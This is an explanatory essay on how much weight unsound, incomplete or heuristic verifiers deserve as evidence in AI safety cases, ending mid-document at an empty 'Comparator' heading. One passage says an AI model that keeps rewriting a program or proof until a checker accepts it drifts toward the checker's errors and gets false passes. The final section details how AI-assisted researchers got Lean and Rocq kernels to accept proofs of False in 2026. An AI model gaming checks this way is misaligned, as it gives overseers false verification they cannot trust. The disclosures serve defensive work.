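# Should unsound or heuristic verification count as evidence in AI safety cases?

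## Safety cases, and what it means for a verifier to be sound

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors have since adopted it. Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to use it too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) should continue without structured safety documentation.

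Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from checkers, which are programs, and sometimes people, that examine the system and give a verdict. Checkers can be wrong. For example, a proof tool may contain a bug, or a team of testers may miss a request that would make the system fail. People who write and review safety cases disagree about how much credit, if any, a fallible checker's verdict deserves.

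### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company puts a small classifier in front of an AI model. The classifier reads each user request and either passes it on or blocks it as harmful. The company claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests get through in deployment. If users send a million harmful requests in a year, the claim holds only if fewer than 100 of them reach the model.

The smallest safety case for this filter has three nodes: a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument connecting them. The evidence might be a trial in which testers sent the filter 50,000 harmful requests and it let one through. The argument is that the test requests resemble those real users will send and the same filter will be deployed, so the failure rate in the trial is a fair guide to the rate in deployment.

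The middle node, which links the evidence to the claim, is easy to leave out because the evidence seems to need no explanation. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares the structure to a legal case, where fingerprints are of little use until an attorney explains to the jury why they support the charge. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls evidence without a link to a claim "merely data". Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, which cover security and other properties as well as safety. Feakins and colleagues found the link missing in one AI framework, which rested the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence. Full-size cases repeat the three-node pattern many times in a tree, where the claims at one level support the claim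 above them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by which of these they attack, and the filter's safety case could face all three kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as it would if reviewers found that 300 of the first 500,000 harmful requests in service got through, or 6 in 10,000. An undercutting defeater breaks the inference but leaves the evidence intact. For example, the trial may have been accurate, but users who meet a block reword their requests until something works, which no tester did. An undermining defeater shows that the evidence itself is bad, as it would be if a third of the "harmful" test requests were in fact harmless. Goodenough and colleagues write the underlying logic as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the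 claim and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The ellipsis is deliberate, because nobody ever has a complete list of defeaters.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a defeater as starting with a vague doubt, which someone must then investigate. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the developers change the case, and perhaps the system too, or they openly accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the defeater stays in the file as a note for the next reviewer who has the same worry. Practice can be looser. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a cyber-misuse case with an open defeater against its evidence that "incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The case's writers did not settle whether they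 would fix the problem or accept it. OpenAI's guidelines require a team member who did not write the safety case to look for holes in it and write a dissenting report, as 卜淑情 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Sound and complete

Before a checker can verify anything, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of the property to be checked. For neural networks, this is usually "for every input *x* in a set *D*, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0". For the filter, *D* might contain one known harmful request and all small variations of it, in the numerical form that the classifier reads, and *f*(*x*) might be the classifier's score for "block" minus its score for "let through". If *f* is positive everywhere in *D*, the filter blocks the request and all of those variations.

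Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, allow a verifier three outputs: true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property is false, and complete if it answers "verified" whenever the property is true. Soundness and completeness each rule out one cell of the table below, which also shows where four common kinds of checker can go wrong.

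| | Verdict: yes ("verified") | Verdict: no ("false" or "unknown") |
|---|---|---|
| **Property true** | Correct | Missed verification. A complete verifier never lands here. A sound but incomplete verifier can, and so can a heuristic estimate. |
| **Property false** | False verification. A sound verifier never lands here. A heuristic estimate can, and so can a search for counterexamples or a bounded check whose verdict someone stretches past its limit. | Correct, or at least harmless |

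Neither soundness nor completeness is useful on its own. A program can be perfectly sound by answering "unknown" to every question, or perfectly complete by always answering "verified". (Lecture slides from the University of Washington include this as a puzzle for students.) Interesting checkers trade a little of one property for a useful amount of the other.

A sound but incomplete verifier typically computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value *f* can take in *D*, since running the classifier on every variation would be infeasible. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1, the property holds. If it runs from −0.2 to 2.1, the part below zero may be real or may only reflect a loose bound, so the verifier has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural network decisions, gives this as the reason such methods are incomplete and contrasts them with exact solvers, which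 can certify any property that holds.

A bounded check tests every case up to a stated limit. For example, it might try all requests of up to three words from a list of 1,000 words, about a billion in total, and confirm that the filter blocks each one that names a listed poison. The result is as good as a proof for those requests, but it doesn't cover longer ones. Reading it as if it did makes the check unsound, even though the program is unchanged.

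A heuristic estimate gives no guarantee in either direction. An analyst or a program uses what is known about the filter to estimate a figure, such as "about 1 in 30,000 gets through", compares it with the claim, and answers yes or no. The figure may be too low or too high, so either answer can be wrong. A "no" also comes without a specific failing request that anyone could inspect.

Unlike the other methods, a search for counterexamples is complete but unsound. A counterexample is a concrete input on which the property fails, and an attack program looks for one by adjusting a request step by step to push *f* below zero. Suppose the program answers "safe" whenever it finds nothing. If the property is true, there is nothing to find, so the program always answers "safe", which makes it complete. If the property is false but the search looks in the wrong places, the program still answers "safe",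 which makes it unsound. Szász and colleagues make this point and add that the search has to run on the system as deployed. If the search does find a counterexample, that result is conclusive once someone has re-run it and seen the property fail, however crude the search was.

That last rule holds for properties of the form "for every *x*". The company's claim is about a rate, so one harmful request that gets through is compatible with "fewer than 1 in 10,000", and refuting the claim requires counting how many get through. We also can't infer anything about the rate in deployment from a sound verdict about the variations of one request without an argument that connects the two.

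### Other uses of the same words

The literature uses these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *FAME* describes soundness as "no false positives", because there a positive is a certificate. In the University of Washington slides, which concern static analysis (checking program code without running it), a sound tool may well produce false positives, because there a positive is an alarm. Both sources describe the same behaviour but use "positive" for opposite results. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens said in a lecture, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". By the same logic, the counterexample search above, which is complete but unsound as a verifier, is a sound bug finder, since every bug it reports is real.

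Papers also differ in how they define soundness and completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm sound only if its counterexamples are genuine and its proofs valid, and complete only if it always produces one or the other in finite time. A search that answers "safe" when it finds no counterexample would not be complete under that definition, because finding nothing is not a proof. It is also safer to apply these terms to a particular program than to a named method. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the original implementation of the DLV method as complete but possibly unsound, and its own implementation as sound but incomplete.

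Assurance 2.0 is the most likely source of confusion because it uses "sound" to describe a whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument valid if its steps fit together logically. They call it sound if, in addition, every piece of evidence crosses some threshold of credibility and every reasoning step has a justification that no remaining credible doubt could overturn. An assurance case can therefore be sound in their sense even if some of its evidence comes from an unsound checker, as long as that evidence crosses the threshold. From here on, "sound" on its own describes a verifier.

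### How a "verified" verdict misleads

Even a verifier that is sound in theory can leave its users with a false belief about the system in three different ways.

A verifier's code can contain a bug even when the theory behind it is flawless, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out. A counterexample to a property that the tool has "verified" exposes such a bug. But when nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the tool is right or the search was too weak. The benchmark therefore consists of problems with counterexamples that its makers planted and hid from the usual attacks.

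The specification may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a sentence like "the tests show the system performs correctly" presupposes that someone has written down what "correct" means. If the filter's specification defines a harmful request as one containing a phrase from a list, a verifier can correctly prove that the filter blocks every such request, but a user who describes the same poison in other words will still get an answer.

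The deployed system may also differ from the one the verifier checked. The company might verify the filter and then ship a compressed copy to save money. A much subtler difference can come from rounding. Verifiers for neural networks usually assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks round, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues note that in standard 64-bit arithmetic, rounding downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in theory and another in a chosen deployment environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

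Engineers use the term trusted base for everything that must be correct for a verdict to be right: the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the stated assumptions, including the assumption that the checked system matches the deployed one. The specification is a separate concern, because even a perfect trusted base will check the wrong property if the specification is wrong. A second, independently written verifier may well catch a bug in the first, but it won't catch an error in a specification they share, so specification errors need a different remedy.

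### The dispute

One side holds that a verdict without a soundness guarantee cannot support a safety claim. A verifier without that guarantee can return "yes" when the property is false, and usually nobody knows how often this happens. The problem is worse for a system with adversaries, because people who want a harmful answer will deliberately look for requests that the check missed. Under this view, developers can still use unsound tools to search for counterexamples and fix whatever they find, but they may not cite an empty search in the safety case as a reason to believe the claim. Aviation's guidance on formal methods leans this way, since it calls for applicants to justify the soundness of each analysis method they use.

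The other side replies that all evidence is fallible and should be weighed, for instance with Bayesian probability. A soundness guarantee holds only if the trusted base is correct. Such guarantees are also rarer than outsiders assume. Smaragdakis tells students that no practical whole-program static analysis that aims to cover every possible behaviour is actually sound. And a rule that admitted only sound verdicts would leave almost no evidence for the filter's claim, because "harmful" has no exact specification and "in deployment" depends on what people will type in the future.

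Bloomfield and Rushby draw on both views. They want the reasoning steps to be deductive wherever possible because, they argue, any weaker step "harbors an anonymous doubt", but they judge evidence by its weight. They leave open how much weight is enough, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* observes that practitioners must propose the thresholds themselves. This is a weakness of the weighing view, since a threshold means little without some idea of how often the checker wrongly reports "verified". The strict view is also incomplete, because it has yet to explain what, other than fallible evidence, could support a claim about a rate in deployment.

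## How far a verdict from a fallible checker should raise confidence

How much a "verified" verdict should count depends on two error rates, and Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose a verifier checks whether the company's filter blocks one known harmful request and all small variations of it. Let *t* be the chance that it answers "verified" if the property holds, and *f* the chance that it answers "verified" if the property does not hold. (This *f* is a probability and has nothing to do with the classifier's score.) A complete verifier has *t* = 1 and a sound one has *f* = 0. By Bayes' rule,

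P(holds | "verified") = P(holds) × *t* / P("verified")

P(fails | "verified") = P(fails) × *f* / P("verified")

Dividing the first line by the second removes P("verified") and leaves the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × *t*/*f*

If someone thinks the property is as likely to hold as not, their prior odds are 1 to 1. With a verifier that has *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.001, a "verified" verdict raises those odds to 600 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If *f* is 0.05 instead, the verdict raises them to only 12 to 1, or 92.3%.

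Both verifiers are incomplete, since they miss 40% of true properties, but this barely affects the credibility of a "verified" verdict as long as *f* is far smaller than *t*. Making the first verifier complete would raise confidence in its "verified" verdicts from 99.8% to 99.9%, and if it verified only a tenth of true properties, confidence would still be 99%. Incompleteness does make these verdicts rarer, which takes up developers' time. Unsoundness weakens every "verified" verdict, so even if the second verifier became complete, confidence in its verdicts would reach only 95.2%.

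The prior matters too. If only 1 in 100 filters of this kind has the property, a "verified" verdict raises the probability that this one does to 86% with the first verifier and 11% with the second. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same effect in a medical test that detects every case of a disease that 1% of people have, but also flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but people who try the puzzle answer 85% on average. One explanation, which Bloomfield and Rushby find plausible, is that people report how strongly the test supports the diagnosis instead of how probable the diagnosis is.

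The ratio *t*/*f* measures how strongly a verdict supports a claim, separately from the prior. Its logarithm is known as Good's measure, after I. J. Good. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example, with probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air", in which software is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely after it passes. Incorrect software passes 33% of the time in this example, so *t*/*f* is only about 3, and the same tests would raise a 50% prior to 75%.

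### Trying until something passes

Now suppose that a developer's training method produces only bad filters, and the developer submits 1,000 of them, rather than one, to the verifier with *f* = 0.001. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A reviewer who starts from even odds and sees only a filter that passed and its certificate will calculate a 99.8% probability that the filter is good.

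The reviewer's *f* should instead be the chance that the whole search would turn up a "verified" filter even if the method is no good, which is 0.63. A method that works would almost certainly turn one up too, so the certificate raises confidence in the method from 50% to only 61%. Disclosing the number of attempts would fix this. If good filters pass 60% of the time, a working method should produce about 600 passes in 1,000 attempts, so a single pass is strong evidence that the method doesn't work.

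An AI model that keeps rewriting a program or a proof until the checker accepts it is running the same kind of search, even if nobody intends it to. The 63% figure assumes independent errors, so it can be too high or too low. A thousand near-copies of one bad filter may all fail the check for the same reason, which makes a false pass less likely. But a search that uses the checker's responses to choose the next candidate will tend to move towards whatever the checker gets wrong, and may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to get a false pass.

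### Why *f* is hard to know

Bugs in a checker are systematic. Suppose a verifier mishandles one type of network layer and returns "verified" for every network that contains it. If 1 in 1,000 of the false properties in a trial involve that layer, the measured *f* will be 0.001. But for a filter that contains the layer, *f* and *t* are both 1, so the verdict carries no information. For other filters, the bug contributes nothing to *f*. The average is wrong for both groups, and running the verifier again will only repeat the same answer. Even a measured error rate therefore needs an argument that the case at hand resembles the cases measured.

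The value of *f* also depends on which claim the verdict is meant to support. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and they recommend judging evidence against the useful one. For example, "The verifier answered 'verified' for all 200 listed requests" is a measured claim, while "The filter stops people from getting instructions for this poison" is a useful one. A verifier can have *f* = 0 for its specification but a large *f* for the useful claim if the specification doesn't cover reworded requests.

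### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some safety arguments conclude that a risk is extremely small, perhaps one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the risk on the assumption that the argument is right. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is right, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

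Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 10⁻³ chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10⁻². The possible flaw alone contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, so the overall risk is about ten thousand times the reported figure. Refining the calculation wouldn't help, since almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A formal proof reduces the risk to zero if its trusted base and specification are correct, so all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one of them is wrong.

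The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine an analysis of whether the RHIC particle collider in the United States could destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". The analysis used about 30 steps to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

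That argument did contain a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, under 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean the machine is dangerous. The formula is hard to apply because, as Ord and colleagues concede, we have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A).

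Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise a risk estimate of one in a billion than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary risks the correction is negligible, perhaps moving 10% to 10.001%. The filter's claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is small enough for the correction to matter. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and 5% of harmful requests would get through in that case, that possibility alone contributes 5 in 10,000 to the estimate.

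Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that reviewers should take a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ at face value, a 10% chance that they should revise it to 10⁻⁶ would raise the overall estimate to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure. They think a second, independent argument would help because it reduces the chance that every argument is wrong.

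The same formula shows how modest confidence can be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby note that early nuclear regulators in effect presumed that a protection system was faulty, and required enough testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no dangerous faults, testing would only have had to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands, which takes much less testing. But confidence alone can't support the most extreme targets. To reach aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ that way, someone would have to be 99.9999999% sure that the system had no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

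### How Assurance 2.0 handles confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0 with confirmation measures such as Good's. To use Good's measure, assessors have to consider how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors experiment with numbers to develop their judgement and then weigh the evidence qualitatively, rather than treat a numerical score as a rigid pass mark.

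Next, assessors decide whether the argument is logically sound and whether any defeater raised against it remains unresolved. They assign a probability only if the argument passes both checks. This prevents a high probability from obscuring a flawed argument, but it doesn't specify how to calculate the probability.

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed calculating confidence in a claim by either multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim or adding up the doubts. Under both rules, confidence falls as the argument grows. If a claim rests on four others, each with 99% confidence, multiplying gives 96%. If each of those four rests on four more, and so on, confidence at the top falls to 85%, then 52%, then 7%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advised using the results mainly to compare arguments, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* repeated this advice when it applied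 the method to AI.

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. Their new method is based on how much of the doubt about a claim each subclaim removes, and the calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
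|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
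| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

The same three figures can give anything from 55% to 99.7% depending on how the subclaims are judged to relate, so that judgement can matter more than the figures. When the relationship is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions and investigating further if the result changes much.

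### The NASA critique

Two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center had already found serious problems with calculations of this kind. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods. Where they could, they reproduced each method's own worked example, changed it, and looked at whether the result moved sensibly. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without an example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that gave them no good basis for a counterexample. (Later accounts, including Bloomfield and Rushby's in 2022, sometimes say that all of the methods failed.)

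One of their examples was a safety argument covering 21 hazards. They replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, and the overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the method. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08 even though the system and the evidence had not changed.

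Another method calculated 89% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire to rate how trustworthy a hazard list was. A list made by two very incompetent engineers could earn a top rating because they had worked independently, they had attended the workshops, and their level of competence was on record.

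Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, which is the same difficulty as not knowing *f*. They don't say that probability theory is wrong. Most of the methods rely on expert judgement to fill the gap, and the papers offer little evidence that experts can do this well. Only two of the twelve came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 master's students and the other a survey that asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of the method. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to test whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

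### Replies to the critique

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) traces some of the strange results to the way methods using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) calculate confidence in a conclusion. These methods count the chance that the conclusion is true even though one of its premises is false. Nešić and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit on confidence, counting only the cases in which all the premises hold and the conclusion follows. If confidence in one premise is 0.1%, the limit can't exceed 0.1%. When they tried the NASA modifications on their method, the results changed as they should. But adding an uncertain premise tends to lower the limit, so large arguments face much the same problem as under Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication rule.

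Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, in Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject an argument with a nearly worthless premise as logically unsound before calculating confidence in it. When they rework the hazard-list example, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% gives 89.9%. Their reply answers the examples with extreme inputs, if assessors notice the bad premise. It is less effective for a premise that is weak but passable, since they concede that their calculations are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many.

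Bloomfield and Rushby's new method can also produce an odd result. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two checks are independent. The method then multiplies this by their 90% confidence in independence to get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. Multiplying treats both checks as worthless if they overlap, but testing would still support 95% confidence even if they overlapped completely. Allowing for that would bring the total to about 99%.

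Others would rather not use numbers. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a probability doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. They would mark a claim true or false only when strong knowledge supports that verdict, and "uncertain" otherwise. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain, so is its conclusion. They haven't yet tested the approach on real cases, and it can't distinguish a slight doubt from a serious one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that practitioners may also dislike using numbers. It describes interviews with 19 of them, only one of whom spoke well of quantitative methods.

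Researchers are still trying to quantify confidence in assurance arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty across a whole argument, and illustrates it with a simple example. The replies to Graydon and Holloway have also relied mostly on worked examples, which can't show whether the resulting numbers predict which systems will fail.

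## Proof checkers that accepted false proofs

In 2026, people working with AI models got several proof checkers to accept proofs of false statements. A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof step by step and is meant to accept it only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Engineers use proof checkers to show that software meets its specification, and mathematicians use them to settle whether a long proof is right. Graydon and Holloway found the strength of evidence hard to measure, but formal proof ought to be the easy case, because a checker's rate of false verification, the *f* in Bayes' rule, should be exactly zero.

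### How a proof checker earns trust

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them. Someone proving a theorem in Lean usually writes commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides", and the programs behind those commands work out the individual logical steps. Users can also write new tactics and change Lean's notation. All of this takes a lot of code, and some of it is bound to be wrong.

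Most of those mistakes do no harm. Tactics must produce a complete proof in a small, explicit language, and a separate program called the kernel checks that proof. If a faulty tactic produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how Lean's kernel works, gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. Lean can also export the proof to a file, so that a kernel written by someone else can check it again.

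A bug in the kernel is different because it can let Lean accept a proof of False, a statement that is supposed to have no proof. Every other statement then becomes provable too, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone has proved both A and not-A. From A they can conclude "A, or the filter blocks every harmful request". Not-A rules out the first half, which leaves the second. The same two steps would prove that the filter blocks nothing. Anyone who knows about such a bug can therefore get a "verified" verdict for any theorem.

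Ordinary testing is bad at finding these bugs. Mario Carneiro, who has written a second Lean kernel in Lean, says in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. People writing normal proofs seldom reach those places, but someone looking for a way to cheat has every reason to try them.

### From a malformed number to Collatz

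In December 2025, the Lean user Jason Rute (2025) warned on the community's forum that an AI could exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look convincing, though he said this had been rare so far. A week later, James Hanson posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a malformed number that Lean's normal way of building numbers could not have produced. Two tools for re-checking proofs accepted it because they loaded Lean's compiled files without checking that the objects inside were well formed. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, rejected it. Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, replied that everyday Lean is essentially a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user.

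In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search for proofs of False. He found seven in Rocq and some in unofficial Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that month that every earlier soundness bug in the official kernel had been caught by at least one independent kernel. Both facts were reassuring about Lean, but one model's failure to find a proof of False is weak evidence that none exists, and newer models soon did better.

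On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checked that definitions and theorems contained no free variables, which are placeholders that mean something only inside a larger expression. It didn't make the same check for opaque declarations, whose contents are hidden from the rest of a proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug gave attackers no new abilities, because using it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

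Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody had found a proof or a counterexample in nearly a century. Kumar's file passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

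Each kernel had a different bug. The official kernel mishandled nested types, where a new type of data appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel checks these by building a simplified auxiliary type and checking that instead. If the new type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what had been put in that position. Nanoda did check that position, but when it handled projections, which pick out one field of a structured object, it didn't verify the name of the type that the field was supposed to come from. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the position that the official kernel never checked.

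According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find this sort of bug.

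De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. That is reasonable, but the protection depended on a week's difference between versions of nanoda. Anyone who had re-checked the proof with a slightly older version would have seen both kernels accept a false theorem.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledged in his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and might find a monstrous one tomorrow. The question in his title concerns a real weakness in Lean's design. The argument for trusting a kernel is that it is small enough to get right, but Lean's kernel handles complicated types, which makes it larger.

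### The August bugs and the second Fermat proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs fixed on 10 August, one of which could get past Comparator if Comparator ran only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, then reported three more ways to prove False, which Lean's developers closed on 21 August. In total, eight soundness bugs in the kernel or the code around it were fixed within a month.

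One of Selsam's bugs arose because the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition was sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returned "no" for expressions that were equal. To save time, the kernel also stored its "yes" results and combined them. When it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it concluded that a equals c. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the kernel could therefore return "no" for a comparison and later return "yes" for the same one, depending on what else it had compared. Neither result would have proved anything false by itself, but a crafted input could exploit the inconsistency to create a computation rule that disagreed with its own stated type, which made it possible to prove False.

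Another of the three bugs is more worrying for anyone who relies on a second kernel, because Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Lean's kernel has to stop people from extracting data from a proof, so it first checks whether it is dealing with a proposition. If it couldn't finish that check, it should have rejected the input, but it treated the input as not being a proposition and skipped the safeguard. The first fix was incomplete because another file contained a copy of the faulty check, which had to be fixed separately.

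De Moura's March statement is still defensible, because Lean's developers believe that Carneiro's kernel, Lean4Lean, doesn't have this bug. But Lean4Lean did have the Collatz bug, while the current version of nanoda didn't. An independent kernel only protects people who run it, so somebody who wanted protection from both bugs would have had to run all three kernels.

Selsam's third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, including the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its maximum, corrupt an object still in use, and use the corruption to prove False. The same release also replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, whose bugs could make Lean produce wrong results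 in rare cases. Even a kernel with flawless logic can produce a wrong result if the software it runs on is faulty.

The next famous false proof exploited a flaw outside the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of Lean that earned the blue check marks Lean shows beside a proved theorem. Its researchers had been using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method when they found the flaw, in a function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code without checking it. By doing the calculation both ways, Trail of Bits "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction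 from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean did record this shortcut. Whenever a proof relies on compiled code, Lean adds an extra axiom, which is a statement assumed without proof. A user who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen it next to the three standard ones, but the blue check marks alone did not show it.

The table sets out which check was missing in each case and what would still have stopped the proof.

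| Case (2026) | Where the fault was | The missing check | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number, January | Tools that load compiled files | Are the stored objects well formed? | Comparator |
| Hulin's bug, July | Official kernel | Does an opaque declaration contain free variables? | Comparator |
| False Collatz disproof, July | Official kernel, and a different bug in nanoda | Does an unused parameter make sense? In nanoda, does a field belong to the type named? | An up-to-date nanoda |
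| Order-dependent equality, August | Official kernel | Does the same question always get the same answer? | Nanoda |
| Proofs mistaken for data, August | Official kernel and nanoda | Did the kernel finish working out the type? | Lean4Lean, its developers believe |
| Overflowing counter, August | Lean's runtime | Has the counter reached its limit? | Nanoda |
| False Fermat proof, September | Compiled code for a text function | Does the compiled code match the definition? | Reading the list of axioms |

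### Comparator and its assumptions

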